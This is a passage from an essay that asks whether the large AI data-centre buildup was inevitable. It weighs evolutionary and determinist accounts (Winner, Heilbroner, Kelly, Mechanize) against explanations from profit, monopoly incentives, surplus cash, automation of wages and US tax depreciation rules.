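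But existing equipment shapes people's interests, so the critics are wrong if they think interests explain everything. Entergy will have a stronger interest in serving data centres after it has built three power stations for one. People maintain momentum because they have something to lose, and what they have to lose depends on what somebody built earlier. Hughes counted these interests as part of momentum from the start, so the objection is weaker against him than against Winner.

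### Sleepwalking past the vote

Winner still thinks somebody controls technology, though not in the way people imagine, so he is not a hard determinist. He invites readers to send him a list of technical changes that people chose, and promises to reply with a list in agreement. But he objects that in many important cases nobody deliberated. He calls this somnambulism, or sleepwalking, a term he prefers to determinism. Americans, he writes, have treated the design of their technical systems as if the delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention had slept through it. He hopes the outcome would be different if they woke up, which a determinist would not expect.

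Winner made the comparison with a constitution central to his famous essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which argues that technical designs resemble laws because they settle how people will live and work for a long time. He gives the example of Cyrus McCormick II, who installed new moulding machines in his Chicago factory in the 1880s while he was fighting a union of skilled ironworkers. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned them after three years, but by then unskilled men had replaced the union's members and the union was broken. The example also counts against Ellul's claim that the more efficient method always wins.

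A design can settle a public question without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which cost more than $50,000, and tougher tomatoes that could survive it. Only large farms could make good use of the machine. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner accepts that the researchers never meant to concentrate the industry, but their work determined, without a vote, who would farm in California.

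Winner then separates technologies that require a certain kind of politics from those that are merely compatible with it. An atom bomb requires a strict chain of command because leaving its use to discussion would be unsafe. Solar panels suit local control, but a central authority could own them all. Very large data centres also seem compatible with more than one arrangement. They suit concentrated private ownership because few organisations can afford one, but a public utility or a group of universities could run the same machines. Some internal discipline is probably unavoidable, since somebody has to schedule the work and protect the equipment, but this does not settle who should own the data centre or what it should compute.

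If designs are like laws, people can debate them like laws, and Winner describes two stages at which they might. They first decide whether to build a technology at all, and if so, they then decide what features it should have. He thinks people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit soon fix their choices. Louisiana's commission faced the first kind of decision, while the rules in Ohio and Texas concern the second and show that it can matter just as much.

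The comparison is imperfect because legislatures publish their laws and can repeal them. Contracts between utilities and data-centre companies are often partly secret, and nobody can repeal a power station, although its owner can close it. In practice, the public therefore has to debate a design before construction, when it knows least about the effects. Still, sleepwalking is a less accurate description than it was a few years ago, because residents in many places are now campaigning against data centres.

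### Unplugging things to learn

Winner is wary of remedies. He lists some sensible principles, for instance that ordinary people should be able to understand the systems they depend on, and that designers should make those systems easy to change. But he admits that such advice has an air of unreality, because the existing systems already occupy the space and use the resources, and nobody really knows how to build the alternatives.

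Winner instead proposes a method of inquiry that he calls epistemological Luddism. Epistemology is the study of knowledge, and the Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. A group would agree in advance to disconnect from some system for a while, without smashing anything or putting lives at risk. They would note what went wrong and which habits they missed, then decide what to reconnect. In some cases they could leave a failing system unrepaired and see what they learned.

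The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), stresses that Winner's proposal is modest. He reads it as a series of small tests that might jolt sleepwalkers awake, not as a grand design for society. He quotes an interview in which Winner describes asking his students to give up, for one week, a technology they relied on every day, and to write down what happened. Nordmann treats the Covid-19 pandemic as the same experiment on an enormous scale, imposed by a virus. He also warns that people won't necessarily learn from taking part in decisions, because they first need an experience that makes the familiar arrangement look questionable.

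Applying the method to the power supply would mean turning a data centre down for some hours and recording which services failed, which moved elsewhere and which nobody missed. Google already knows that some of its AI work can wait. In August 2025 it announced agreements with two American utilities to reduce or postpone some of that work when power is short. But Google chooses which work to postpone and how much to tell the public. A student can put her own phone in a drawer for a week without asking anyone, but a town would need the owner's consent, or a law overriding it, to turn down a data centre.

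## Evolutionary accounts: inventions that follow from earlier inventions

Winner starts with technologies that already exist and asks what people must do to keep them running. Evolutionary accounts try to explain why those technologies appeared. In these accounts, inventions descend from earlier inventions, much as species do. On this view, today's data centres descend from the telegraph by way of transistors and graphics processors, and the people at each stage mostly took the next step open to them.

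The idea that machines evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper. He proposed sorting machines into genera and species, and described the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He admitted that no two steam engines had yet produced offspring, but pointed out that machines already helped make other machines. He expected machines to replace humans as the dominant kind of being, and concluded, perhaps not quite seriously, that people should destroy them all.

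The American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, focused more on the order of inventions. He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". Like Ellul, he cited simultaneous invention as evidence. He also argued that technology seldom leaps ahead and that scientists can roughly predict what will be possible in a few decades. The last claim is doubtful. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they could not.

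Heilbroner's explanation of why inventions appear in a particular order is better than his evidence that they do. He argues that a society can build only what someone understands and its workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-powered toy in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful steam engine until foundries could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Many other industries also had to adapt, which took a large stock of capital. AI fits this explanation well, because researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by the 1980s, but no factory could yet make processors fast enough to do much with them.

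Heilbroner also limits the claim by noting that some societies have little interest in improving production, and that rewards and policies influence what inventors work on. He thought machines seemed to control people mainly under capitalism, or under a socialism that aimed for maximum output, because the means of controlling technology were still primitive. So he is a determinist about the order of inventions, but his view of how fast they come and what people use them for is much closer to political economy.

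The historian George Basalla made a fuller comparison with Darwin's theory in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argued that every new artefact has ancestors. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, for example, resembled hand-turned gins that Indians had used for centuries. In his account, inventors produce far more variants than anyone needs, and buyers, armies, governments and fashions select a few of them. Basalla did not think that this process amounted to progress. He also rejected the idea that needs determine inventions, since the first cars were not a response to a shortage of horses.

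Like Ellul, the economist Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies combine existing ones, so the number of possible variants grows very fast. With n components there are 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more, or 1,013 for ten components and over a million for twenty. Most are useless, but the number of useful ones still grows.

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak had tested the idea in 2006 with a simulation. Their program started with one very simple logic circuit, joined circuits at random, and kept any result that met a need on a list. It eventually produced circuits that could add eight-digit binary numbers. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler needs off the list, the complicated circuits did not appear, because the program no longer kept the steps that led to them.

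This supports the idea of a sequence, but the two researchers supplied the list of needs. In an economy, that list is replaced by what people will pay for. Video games gave chipmakers a market for parallel processors long before anyone could sell much AI. Without that market, a step on the way to today's models might have been missing.

Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, goes furthest, crediting technology as a whole, which he calls the technium, with tendencies of its own. He thinks that once the parts of an invention exist, the invention becomes inevitable in outline, though not in detail. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, wires and bases. In Kelly's view, someone was bound to make an electric bulb, though not with Edison's particular design.

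The more vaguely one describes an invention, the safer it is to claim that it is inevitable, as Kelly recognises. In 1960, one could have predicted "a machine that learns from examples" with much more confidence than "a very large neural network in a building that uses a gigawatt of power".

### Where machines differ from species

Biology is a good guide to how technology accumulates, because people copy what works and others improve the copies. *The cultural evolution of technology* points out that even the essential tools of simple foraging societies are usually beyond what one person could invent. Similarly, nobody at a chip company could design a modern processor alone.

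The comparison fails because new variants arise differently in technology and biology. Mutations occur independently of what an organism needs, whereas engineers design for a purpose and discard most bad ideas before building anything. Kelly grants this in *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, a post on his blog The Technium, where he names conscious design as the main difference between biological and technological evolution.

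Inventors also borrow across lineages, which animals can hardly ever do. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, which describes a project to map all major inventions and the links between them, connects the revolver with the film camera. In the 1880s Étienne-Jules Marey photographed birds in flight with a gun-shaped camera whose photographic plate turned much like a revolver's cylinder. AI developers similarly borrowed graphics processors from games.

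Foresight matters most in investment. Natural selection depends on how organisms have actually performed, whereas investors pay for machines because of how they expect them to perform, and can keep funding a variant for years before it earns anything. Much AI capital is funded this way, so its growth shows that investors expect huge data centres to prove fitter than the alternatives, or that they dare not be without them, as in the political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition. It does not show that these data centres have already proved fitter.

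### "The future of AI is already written"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, three AI entrepreneurs, make the boldest recent argument of this kind in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They expect AI that fully replaces human workers to arrive whatever anyone decides, because it will be possible and profitable. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

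They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A reader who believes that refusing to help is pointless is more likely to apply. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Inventions depend on earlier ones, forming a tree that nobody designed. Evolutionary accounts treat independent discoveries of the same thing as evidence that people are not free to choose among many good branches. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, and in 1937 Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines. Isolated societies converge too. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency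 and tax collectors.

Barnett and his co-authors add that invention is quick once the conditions are right. They estimate from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also argue that people can hold back a technology, as they have with nuclear power and human cloning, only when it offers no quick and overwhelming advantage.

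Leaders of AI companies often talk in a similar way. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes technology taking humanity from the Stone Age to farming, then to industry, and then towards advanced AI. The paper objects that this presents recent investment decisions as the next step in a natural series. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) adds that people who believe a transformation is coming feel pressure to reach it first.

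Calling the AI buildup inevitable could mean that somebody was bound to invent capable AI, that AI was bound to take the form of giant neural networks, or that it was bound to attract nearly a trillion dollars a year by 2026. People who argue that the invention was inevitable often assume that the form and the spending were too, but each claim needs its own evidence.

### Would somebody have invented it?

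AI has its own cases of repeated invention. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the network's error. Seppo Linnainmaa in Finland published the underlying calculation in 1970, Paul Werbos in the United States proposed a similar method in 1974, and several other researchers worked it out again in the mid-1980s. In 2011 and 2012, groups in Switzerland and Canada won image-recognition contests with networks trained on graphics processors. If any one of these people had chosen another career, the others would probably still have developed these methods.

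Lists of such cases show that repeated invention happens, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looks instead for studies that start from a full set of ideas. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in one database, and 2.9% of the proteins there had more than one independent discoverer. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

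Clancy then asks what would happen if the person with an idea gave it up. If the chance that somebody else publishes it in any one year is p, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is (1 − p)^20. With p at 2–3%, this is 54–67%, so an ordinary idea would more likely than not stay undiscovered for those twenty years. But more researchers work on problems that they expect to be important, which raises p. If p were 10%, which Clancy offers only as an illustration, the chance that the idea stays undiscovered would fall to 12%. Researchers had expected intelligent machines to be important since at least the 1950s, so AI was among the ideas that many people were looking for.

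Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, search for repeated discovery on a much larger scale. For each scientific paper, they count the later papers that cite it but not its references (Nᵢ), those that cite both (Nⱼ), and those that cite only its references (Nₖ). They then calculate

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

A high score means researchers have started to cite the new paper instead of the older work it built on. When several high-scoring papers displace the same older paper, Li and his colleagues treat them as versions of one breakthrough. They applied this method to 12,564 influential papers, found that breakthroughs come in clusters, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable when the intellectual conditions are right.

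The method probably counts too many simultaneous discoveries, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. It describes Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix independently in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had used Franklin and Gosling's X-ray data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) uses a related approach and reports that 64 of 80 candidate papers were simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of these, however, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, which leaves 34.

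All of these studies also leave out inventions that nobody made, so they cannot show what share of possible inventions people find. The historian David Edgerton, quoted in *Electrification, Refrigerators, and the Social Construction of Technology* (2016), complains that supposed histories of invention are really "histories of the invention of only some of the technologies" that later succeeded.

In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) argues that lists of repeated inventions show that Edison was replaceable among people who understood electricity, but not that anyone was bound to understand it. Mokyr believes that without the West, humanity would probably never have had digital computers, though he cannot test this either.

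The narrower finding is enough to explain the buildup. By 2010 thousands of researchers in many countries knew the same mathematics and had similar chips and a fast-growing supply of digital text and pictures, so somebody would very probably have built capable AI within a few decades.

### Societies that took other paths

Kelly tries to avoid the problem of shared knowledge by going back to prehistory, when continents had little contact. He and a statistician compared the order in which 53 inventions appeared in three regions, which were Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 no relation. Adding the Americas, where people had made 22 of the inventions, lowered it to 0.85.

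These figures are high, but the list leaves out inventions that did not appear in all three of the original regions. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since people need thread before they can make cloth. And the first settlers of the Americas brought tools and skills from Asia, so their later inventions did not start from nothing.

The Mechanize comparison of the Aztecs with the Spanish has the same weakness, because it is a list of similarities. Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI start-up, lists differences in *Technocalvinism*, whose title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until the fourteenth century AD.

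A determinist can answer that the Aztecs had no animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people can push them. If the determinist then says that Mexico City is full of wheels today, Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because any missing invention can be counted as one that has not arrived yet. He seems right. A theory that allows a delay of several centuries does not help explain what companies did between 2023 and 2026.

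Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected many more cases of divergence. *No True Scotland* mentions Cahokia, a city near present-day St Louis with a powerful hierarchy and no writing, and the stick charts of Pacific navigators. The Khitan, who ruled part of northern China from the tenth century to the twelfth, had one government for nomads and another for farmers. Maas argues that determinists who dismiss such peoples as not truly technological are assuming what they want to prove.

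Heilbroner did give a reason for treating premodern societies differently. In a later essay that Maas quotes, he wrote that one can say much more about the path of technical change where an "economic force field" guides it, as in nineteenth-century America, than in ancient China or Rome. Maas doubts that the break was so sharp. But if Heilbroner was right, capitalism explains much of the path's regularity, and a political economist could accept most of his account.

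The cases of divergence show that complex societies can do without things that others consider basic, but they are weaker evidence about today's AI companies, which read the same papers, buy from many of the same suppliers and compete for the same researchers. Isolation seems to make a large difference. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists on opposite sides could no longer easily read each other's journals and their research topics drifted further apart each year. After the Cold War, an American mathematician got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. American and Chinese companies that build similar data centres are therefore not running independent experiments.

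### The steady growth of chip density

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components that chipmakers could economically fit on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. Forty years at that pace multiplies the number by 2^20, or about a million. This steady growth makes chipmaking look like one of the best candidates for a technology with an inner logic.

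In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), the historian Paul Ceruzzi challenged fellow historians, most of whom reject determinism, to explain why politics and culture had so little effect on the course of Moore's law. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* also includes Moore's law among trends that "don't waver despite attempts to shift them".

But a smooth curve does not necessarily reflect a law. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal output to technology and then to thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has since used Moore's law similarly to argue that humans and machines will merge in the 2040s.

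The other explanation is that the industry was meeting its own targets. From the early 1990s, American chipmakers published joint roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when. These roadmaps later became international. A chipmaker that fell behind could lose its customers, and an equipment supplier that moved too early might find no buyers for its machines. Moore later called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

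But nobody can meet a target that physics rules out. Airlines would have liked aircraft that doubled in speed every few years, yet passenger jets are no faster than they were in the 1960s. Transistors could shrink a very long way and still work because of physics, not planning. The roadmaps therefore explain the regular pace of improvement much better than they explain why it could continue for so long. Each step also cost more than the last. Around 2000 more than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips, and twenty years later only three could. The curve would have flattened much earlier if customers had stopped paying for new generations.

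It did change in one respect. By about 2005, chipmakers could no longer make processors run much faster without overheating them. They put more processors side by side instead, which helps only with work that can be divided into many parts, such as training a neural network.

### Merit and available chips

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. For decades they had few successes on ordinary processors, which do most operations one after another, but they did much better on chips made for video games.

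In 2012 researchers at Google and Stanford trained a network with about a billion connections on 1,000 computers. Most laboratories could not use a method that needed so many computers, however good it was. In 2013 Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford trained a network of similar size on three computers with graphics processors.

Neural networks also had merits of their own. In the best-known image-recognition contest of 2012, the winning network had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the best rival method. Other kinds of AI had also had specialized hardware. In the 1980s, several companies sold computers built to run Lisp, the main language for programs that reasoned with explicit rules. Cheaper general-purpose machines overtook the Lisp computers, and the programs proved hard to extend.

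So the chips probably affected when neural networks succeeded more than whether they did. In an online comment, Maas accepts that the hardware lottery was real in early AI but doubts that it caused permanent lock-in, meaning an early advantage that later rivals cannot overcome. Lock-in is harder to judge now. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, became popular partly because its work divides well among parallel processors. Chipmakers have since designed processors around it, so a different approach would have to compete on hardware made for transformers.

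Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a similar view of technology in general. He expects the major kinds of technology to be invented eventually, but thinks policy can greatly change their timing, order and details. Large neural networks may well count as a major kind. Whether a few companies train them in giant data centres or many organisations train smaller ones looks more like a detail in Clancy's sense, even though it matters a great deal.

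### Why so much money, so soon

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI identified a technical reason for size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a standard measure of prediction error falls steadily as developers use more computing power. The error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing reduced it by about 11%.

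This helps explain why companies that wanted better models made them bigger, but the formula does not determine where to stop. Each further 11% improvement requires ten times as much computing as the last, and someone has to decide whether it is worth the money. A public laboratory with a fixed budget could have read the same paper and stopped much earlier.

The Mechanize example of GPT-4 does not fill this gap. Barnett and his co-authors infer when enough computing power existed from Nvidia's revenue, which records what customers paid for chips. They show that a company used the chips soon after others had bought plenty of them, but an account of AI capital has to explain why people bought them. The dates do not fit well either. If the necessary computing power existed around 2020, spending by the cloud companies did not rise sharply until four years later.

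Drago traces the boom to particular decisions. Google published the transformer in 2017 when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no financial return. It then released ChatGPT, although most people in the company did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

That claim is probably too strong. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and other companies would have released one before long. But a delay of even three or four years could have changed who owned the leading models, how much chips cost and what governments had decided in the meantime. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technological determinist, makes a similar point about the British Empire. The empire was bound to break up, but Canada left it gradually and peacefully, while India's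 independence came with mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths. People might also become better at making decisions together, which would make their past failures to control technology a poor guide to the future.

Many inventions have existed for years without attracting much capital. Heilbroner mentions interchangeable parts, which let a factory assemble guns or clocks without fitting each piece by hand. The system appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not take root in either country because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Kelly describes six wartime teams in four countries that each worked out an essential formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Only two of them used it in their experiments, and only the Americans built a bomb during the war.

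Companies can also invest in a technology too early. On The Technium, Kelly separates two meanings of "inevitable": that somebody will make a thing at least once, and that it will come into general use. AT&T showed a working picture phone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and offered a commercial service, but never had more than about 500 subscribers and gave up after ten years. Kelly wonders whether the device was "more inevitable over a 50-year span". Video calls did eventually become common, mostly on laptops and mobile phones unrelated to AT&T's equipment.

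## The case from profit, market power and finance

Political economists begin with the fact that somebody has to pay for whatever engineers make possible. AT&T, for example, could afford to spend ten years on a picture phone that hardly anyone wanted because it had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. In the AI buildup, a small number of people decide what to pay for. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

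The British economics writer Grace Blakeley (2026), in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, argues that the $1 trillion big technology companies have invested since the boom began could have gone into housing, medicines or renewable energy, but that a few owners chose data centres instead. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI*, which opens with the same paragraphs, blames the boom on the investment decisions of "concentrated capital", not on consumer demand.

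Other writers on the left agree that owners drive the buildup but disagree about their motives. Blakeley thinks giant companies can ignore profit for years while they pursue a monopoly. Scott Timcke, by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* that investors are pouring money into AI out of weakness, because they can't find enough profitable uses for it elsewhere. New Left Review's *After AI* describes a plan to sell AI cheaply until customers depend on it, and then raise the price.

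### Profits worth defending

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, admitted that his company might be spending too much on AI, but said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (NBC DFW). Zuckerberg took the same view a year later. He spoke of possibly "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" but thought that missing out on AI was a far greater risk (Fortune, 2025). Pichai had not changed his mind by February 2026 (Nolan, 2026).

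Some arithmetic shows why a rich company might think this way. Let C be the loss from spending too much, L the loss from missing out, and p the chance that AI matters enough to cause L. Spending is the better bet when pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L). If C is $200 billion and L is $1.8 trillion, slightly less than Meta's market value when Zuckerberg spoke, a chance of just over 10% is enough. A company with much less to lose from missing out would need a much higher chance to justify risking the same C.

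Economists outside the Marxist tradition have a similar theory, which helps explain the timing of the buildup. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product partly replaces the monopolist's own sales. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the incentive can reverse once a rival is ready to enter the market. The monopolist is then willing to spend more than the rival, because it stands to lose its monopoly profits while the rival can gain only the smaller profits of a competitive market. Google's behaviour fits both halves of the theory. It was slow to release a capable chatbot it had built before ChatGPT, then spent heavily after OpenAI had shown that people might ask a chatbot instead of a search engine.

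This explains the 2024 take-off better than a general desire for profit does, since Google wanted profit just as much in 2015. It fits Microsoft less well, because Microsoft backed OpenAI early and hoped to take customers from Google. Executives also have an obvious reason to tell shareholders that heavy spending is the cautious choice.

It is doubtful that any company will win a monopoly in AI. Blakeley points to Amazon, which lost money for years while investors bet, correctly, that it would come to dominate its market. But she thinks the same bet is failing in AI, because several American companies sell similar models and Chinese companies sell cheaper ones. Timcke adds that high fixed costs push developers to sell below cost to gain customers, which hurts all developers. According to New Left Review, lock-in could bring the big companies large profits, and they will pursue it even if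 many AI firms fail, but disappointing uptake by businesses is an obstacle. So far businesses can often switch models fairly easily, though this will get harder as AI becomes part of their files, software and daily routines.

### Money in search of a use

Overaccumulation is a state in which there is more capital looking for profit than there are profitable uses for it. Timcke's explanation of how it arises comes from Marx. Let c be spending on machines and materials, v spending on wages, and s the surplus that workers produce beyond their wages. The rate of profit is

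r = s / (c + v).

If c, v and s are all 100, the rate of profit is 50%. If competition then forces companies to triple c, their spending on machines, while v and s stay the same, the rate falls to 25%. Each company gains by mechanising before its rivals, but once all have mechanised, they earn less on each dollar invested. Owners then look for other places to invest, including shares and other claims on profits not yet made, which Marx called fictitious capital.

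AI is using more and more machinery. Timcke cites estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about $100 million to train GPT-4 by 2023, with later models expected to cost $500 million or more. He also cites studies that find a long decline in the average rate of profit across large economies. He calls the AI figures consistent with Marx's theory rather than proof of it. The theory also assumes that only human labour creates surplus, which most economists reject. Even on Marx's terms, better machines can raise surplus value (s) enough to offset the increase in constant capital (c).

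The companies building the data centres don't look short of profit. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported $315 billion in American profits for 2025, over a third more than the year before (Gardner 2026, *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*). A simpler version of the overaccumulation argument fits them better: they earn more than they can usefully invest in search, shopping or social media. Groz (2026) puts the cash reserves of six highly profitable American companies at close to half a trillion dollars, although one of them, JPMorgan Chase, is a bank and needs large reserves for other reasons.

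This concern also appears in non-Marxist economics. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on bad ones, because a bigger company gives them more power. His main example was the oil companies, which kept exploring for oil when they could have bought it more cheaply by acquiring their competitors.

Surplus cash can explain how Alphabet, Amazon and Meta started building so quickly, but not why they continued after the surplus was gone. By the third quarter of 2026, all three were spending more cash than they took in. They also didn't have to invest the surplus while they had it, because a company can always return spare cash to its shareholders. In 2024 Alphabet spent about $62 billion buying back its own shares, more than the roughly $52 billion it spent on capital equipment.

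Surplus money may also help explain the form of the buildup. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow says that AI appeals to finance because money can stand in for scarce experts: "You can just throw money at the problem." The scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 had this appeal because they implied that anyone could get a better model by buying more computing. Small, specialised programs would have needed experts in many fields and been harder to turn into one enormous investment. Companies still need some experts, however, and Timcke notes that they now offer leading AI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million or more.

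### Wages as the prize

New Left Review quotes an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that AI providers would need about $650 billion in revenue every year to earn a 10% return on their expected investment. That would be about $35 a month from every iPhone user, but only about 4% of the more than $15 trillion that American employers pay each year in wages and benefits. A product that does part of people's jobs is therefore much more promising to an investor than one that people buy for fun.

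In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), economists who do not oppose markets as such, ask why companies seem keener to replace workers than to make their skills more valuable. Part of their answer is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the company can't do without them. If managers make these workers replaceable, the extra pay can go to shareholders instead. A company may gain from this even when the machine lowers total output, if the owners' share grows enough to outweigh the loss. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had earlier found that companies do aim automation at tasks that carry this kind of extra pay.

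The same technology can be used to assist workers or to supervise them. The economists give the example of an AI assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest, intended to help low-paid workers act more independently. It reads work orders, suggests the right product for a grease stain and checks the result by camera. Amazon manages and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app that the economists guess is technically not very different. An account based only on what computers can do would have trouble explaining why employers use such similar technology so differently.

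The argument is weak on measurement. The three economists say that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes into replacing people, and they rely on anecdotes. They also admit that tools which help workers may be less profitable or harder to build. They put part of the blame on AI researchers' ambition, present since the field began, to build machines that can outthink people at everything. That ambition is older than the present owners' interest in AI, and some researchers would probably hold it without any prospect of profit.

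Automation doesn't always reduce labour's share of the value produced. That share rose across the whole economy for most of the twentieth century, while factories were automating fast, because new industries created new kinds of skilled work. In American manufacturing, however, it fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

### How taxes favour machines

Tax law can encourage companies to replace people even when machines are no better at the job. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a tax reform in 2017.

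Their model treats production as a range of tasks, ordered from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people. A company uses a machine for task x if

R/ψₖ(x) ≤ w/ψₗ(x),

where R is the cost of using a machine, w is the wage, and ψₖ and ψₗ are how much of the task a machine and a worker can do. Taxes alter R and w, and so move the point at which companies switch from people to machines. Suppose, for instance, that a worker can do a job for $100 and a machine for $105. If taxes add 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of the machine, the company will pay $110 for the machine rather than $125 for the worker, although the machine uses up more resources.

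About half of the fall in the tax on equipment came from depreciation rules, which govern how soon a company may deduct the price of a machine from its taxable profit. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full price at once, but from 2023 the share they could deduct immediately shrank every year. It was 40% for most equipment put into service in 2025, according to the IRS, and was due to reach zero in 2027. In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that permanently restored the full immediate deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. Brosy, in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, cites an official estimate that this will cost the government $363 billion over ten years. Business lobbies had pressed hard for the change, according to Quartz.

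AI companies benefited immediately. PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout* reports that Amazon's current US taxes fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion in a year when its US profit rose by 44.5%, and that much data-centre equipment qualifies for the write-off. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favours higher taxes on companies, attributes about $68 billion in tax breaks to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). That figure covers all federal income tax breaks, not just the write-off.

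Much of this is tax postponed rather than cancelled. Without the special rule, a company would deduct the price of a server over about six tax years. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, deducting it all in the first year is worth about $2.60 on a $100 server. But a company that buys more servers every year can keep postponing tax, so its tax bill stays lower than it would be without the rule until its spending levels off.

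Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the idea that the law favours machines. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026) argues that an immediate write-off treats machines and wages equally, because companies also deduct wages in full as soon as they pay them. He thinks the 5% estimate fails to account properly for postponed tax, and that the overall burdens on capital and labour are about the same. He is right about the deduction. ITEP complains that a company can deduct a $500,000 machine at once but must deduct $500,000 in wages over ten years, but the company in that example also pays the wages over ten years. Michel's argument is weaker when a company borrows to buy the machine, because it can usually deduct the interest as well as the price.

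Whether or not the tax rules are fair, they can't have caused the boom. The cloud companies' spending started rising rapidly in 2024, when the write-off was shrinking and nobody knew whether Congress would restore it. Brosy reports an estimate that the permanent write-off and two related changes will raise American investment by 1.5% in 2035, while Vanguard puts the growth in the cloud companies' spending at 87% in 2026 alone.

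### What shareholders reward

A company with a high share price can use its shares to pay engineers and buy other firms, and can raise money cheaply, long before its investments earn anything. In *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*, Gerut (2026) links spending on data centres to record valuations of technology companies and says it now helps keep share prices high.

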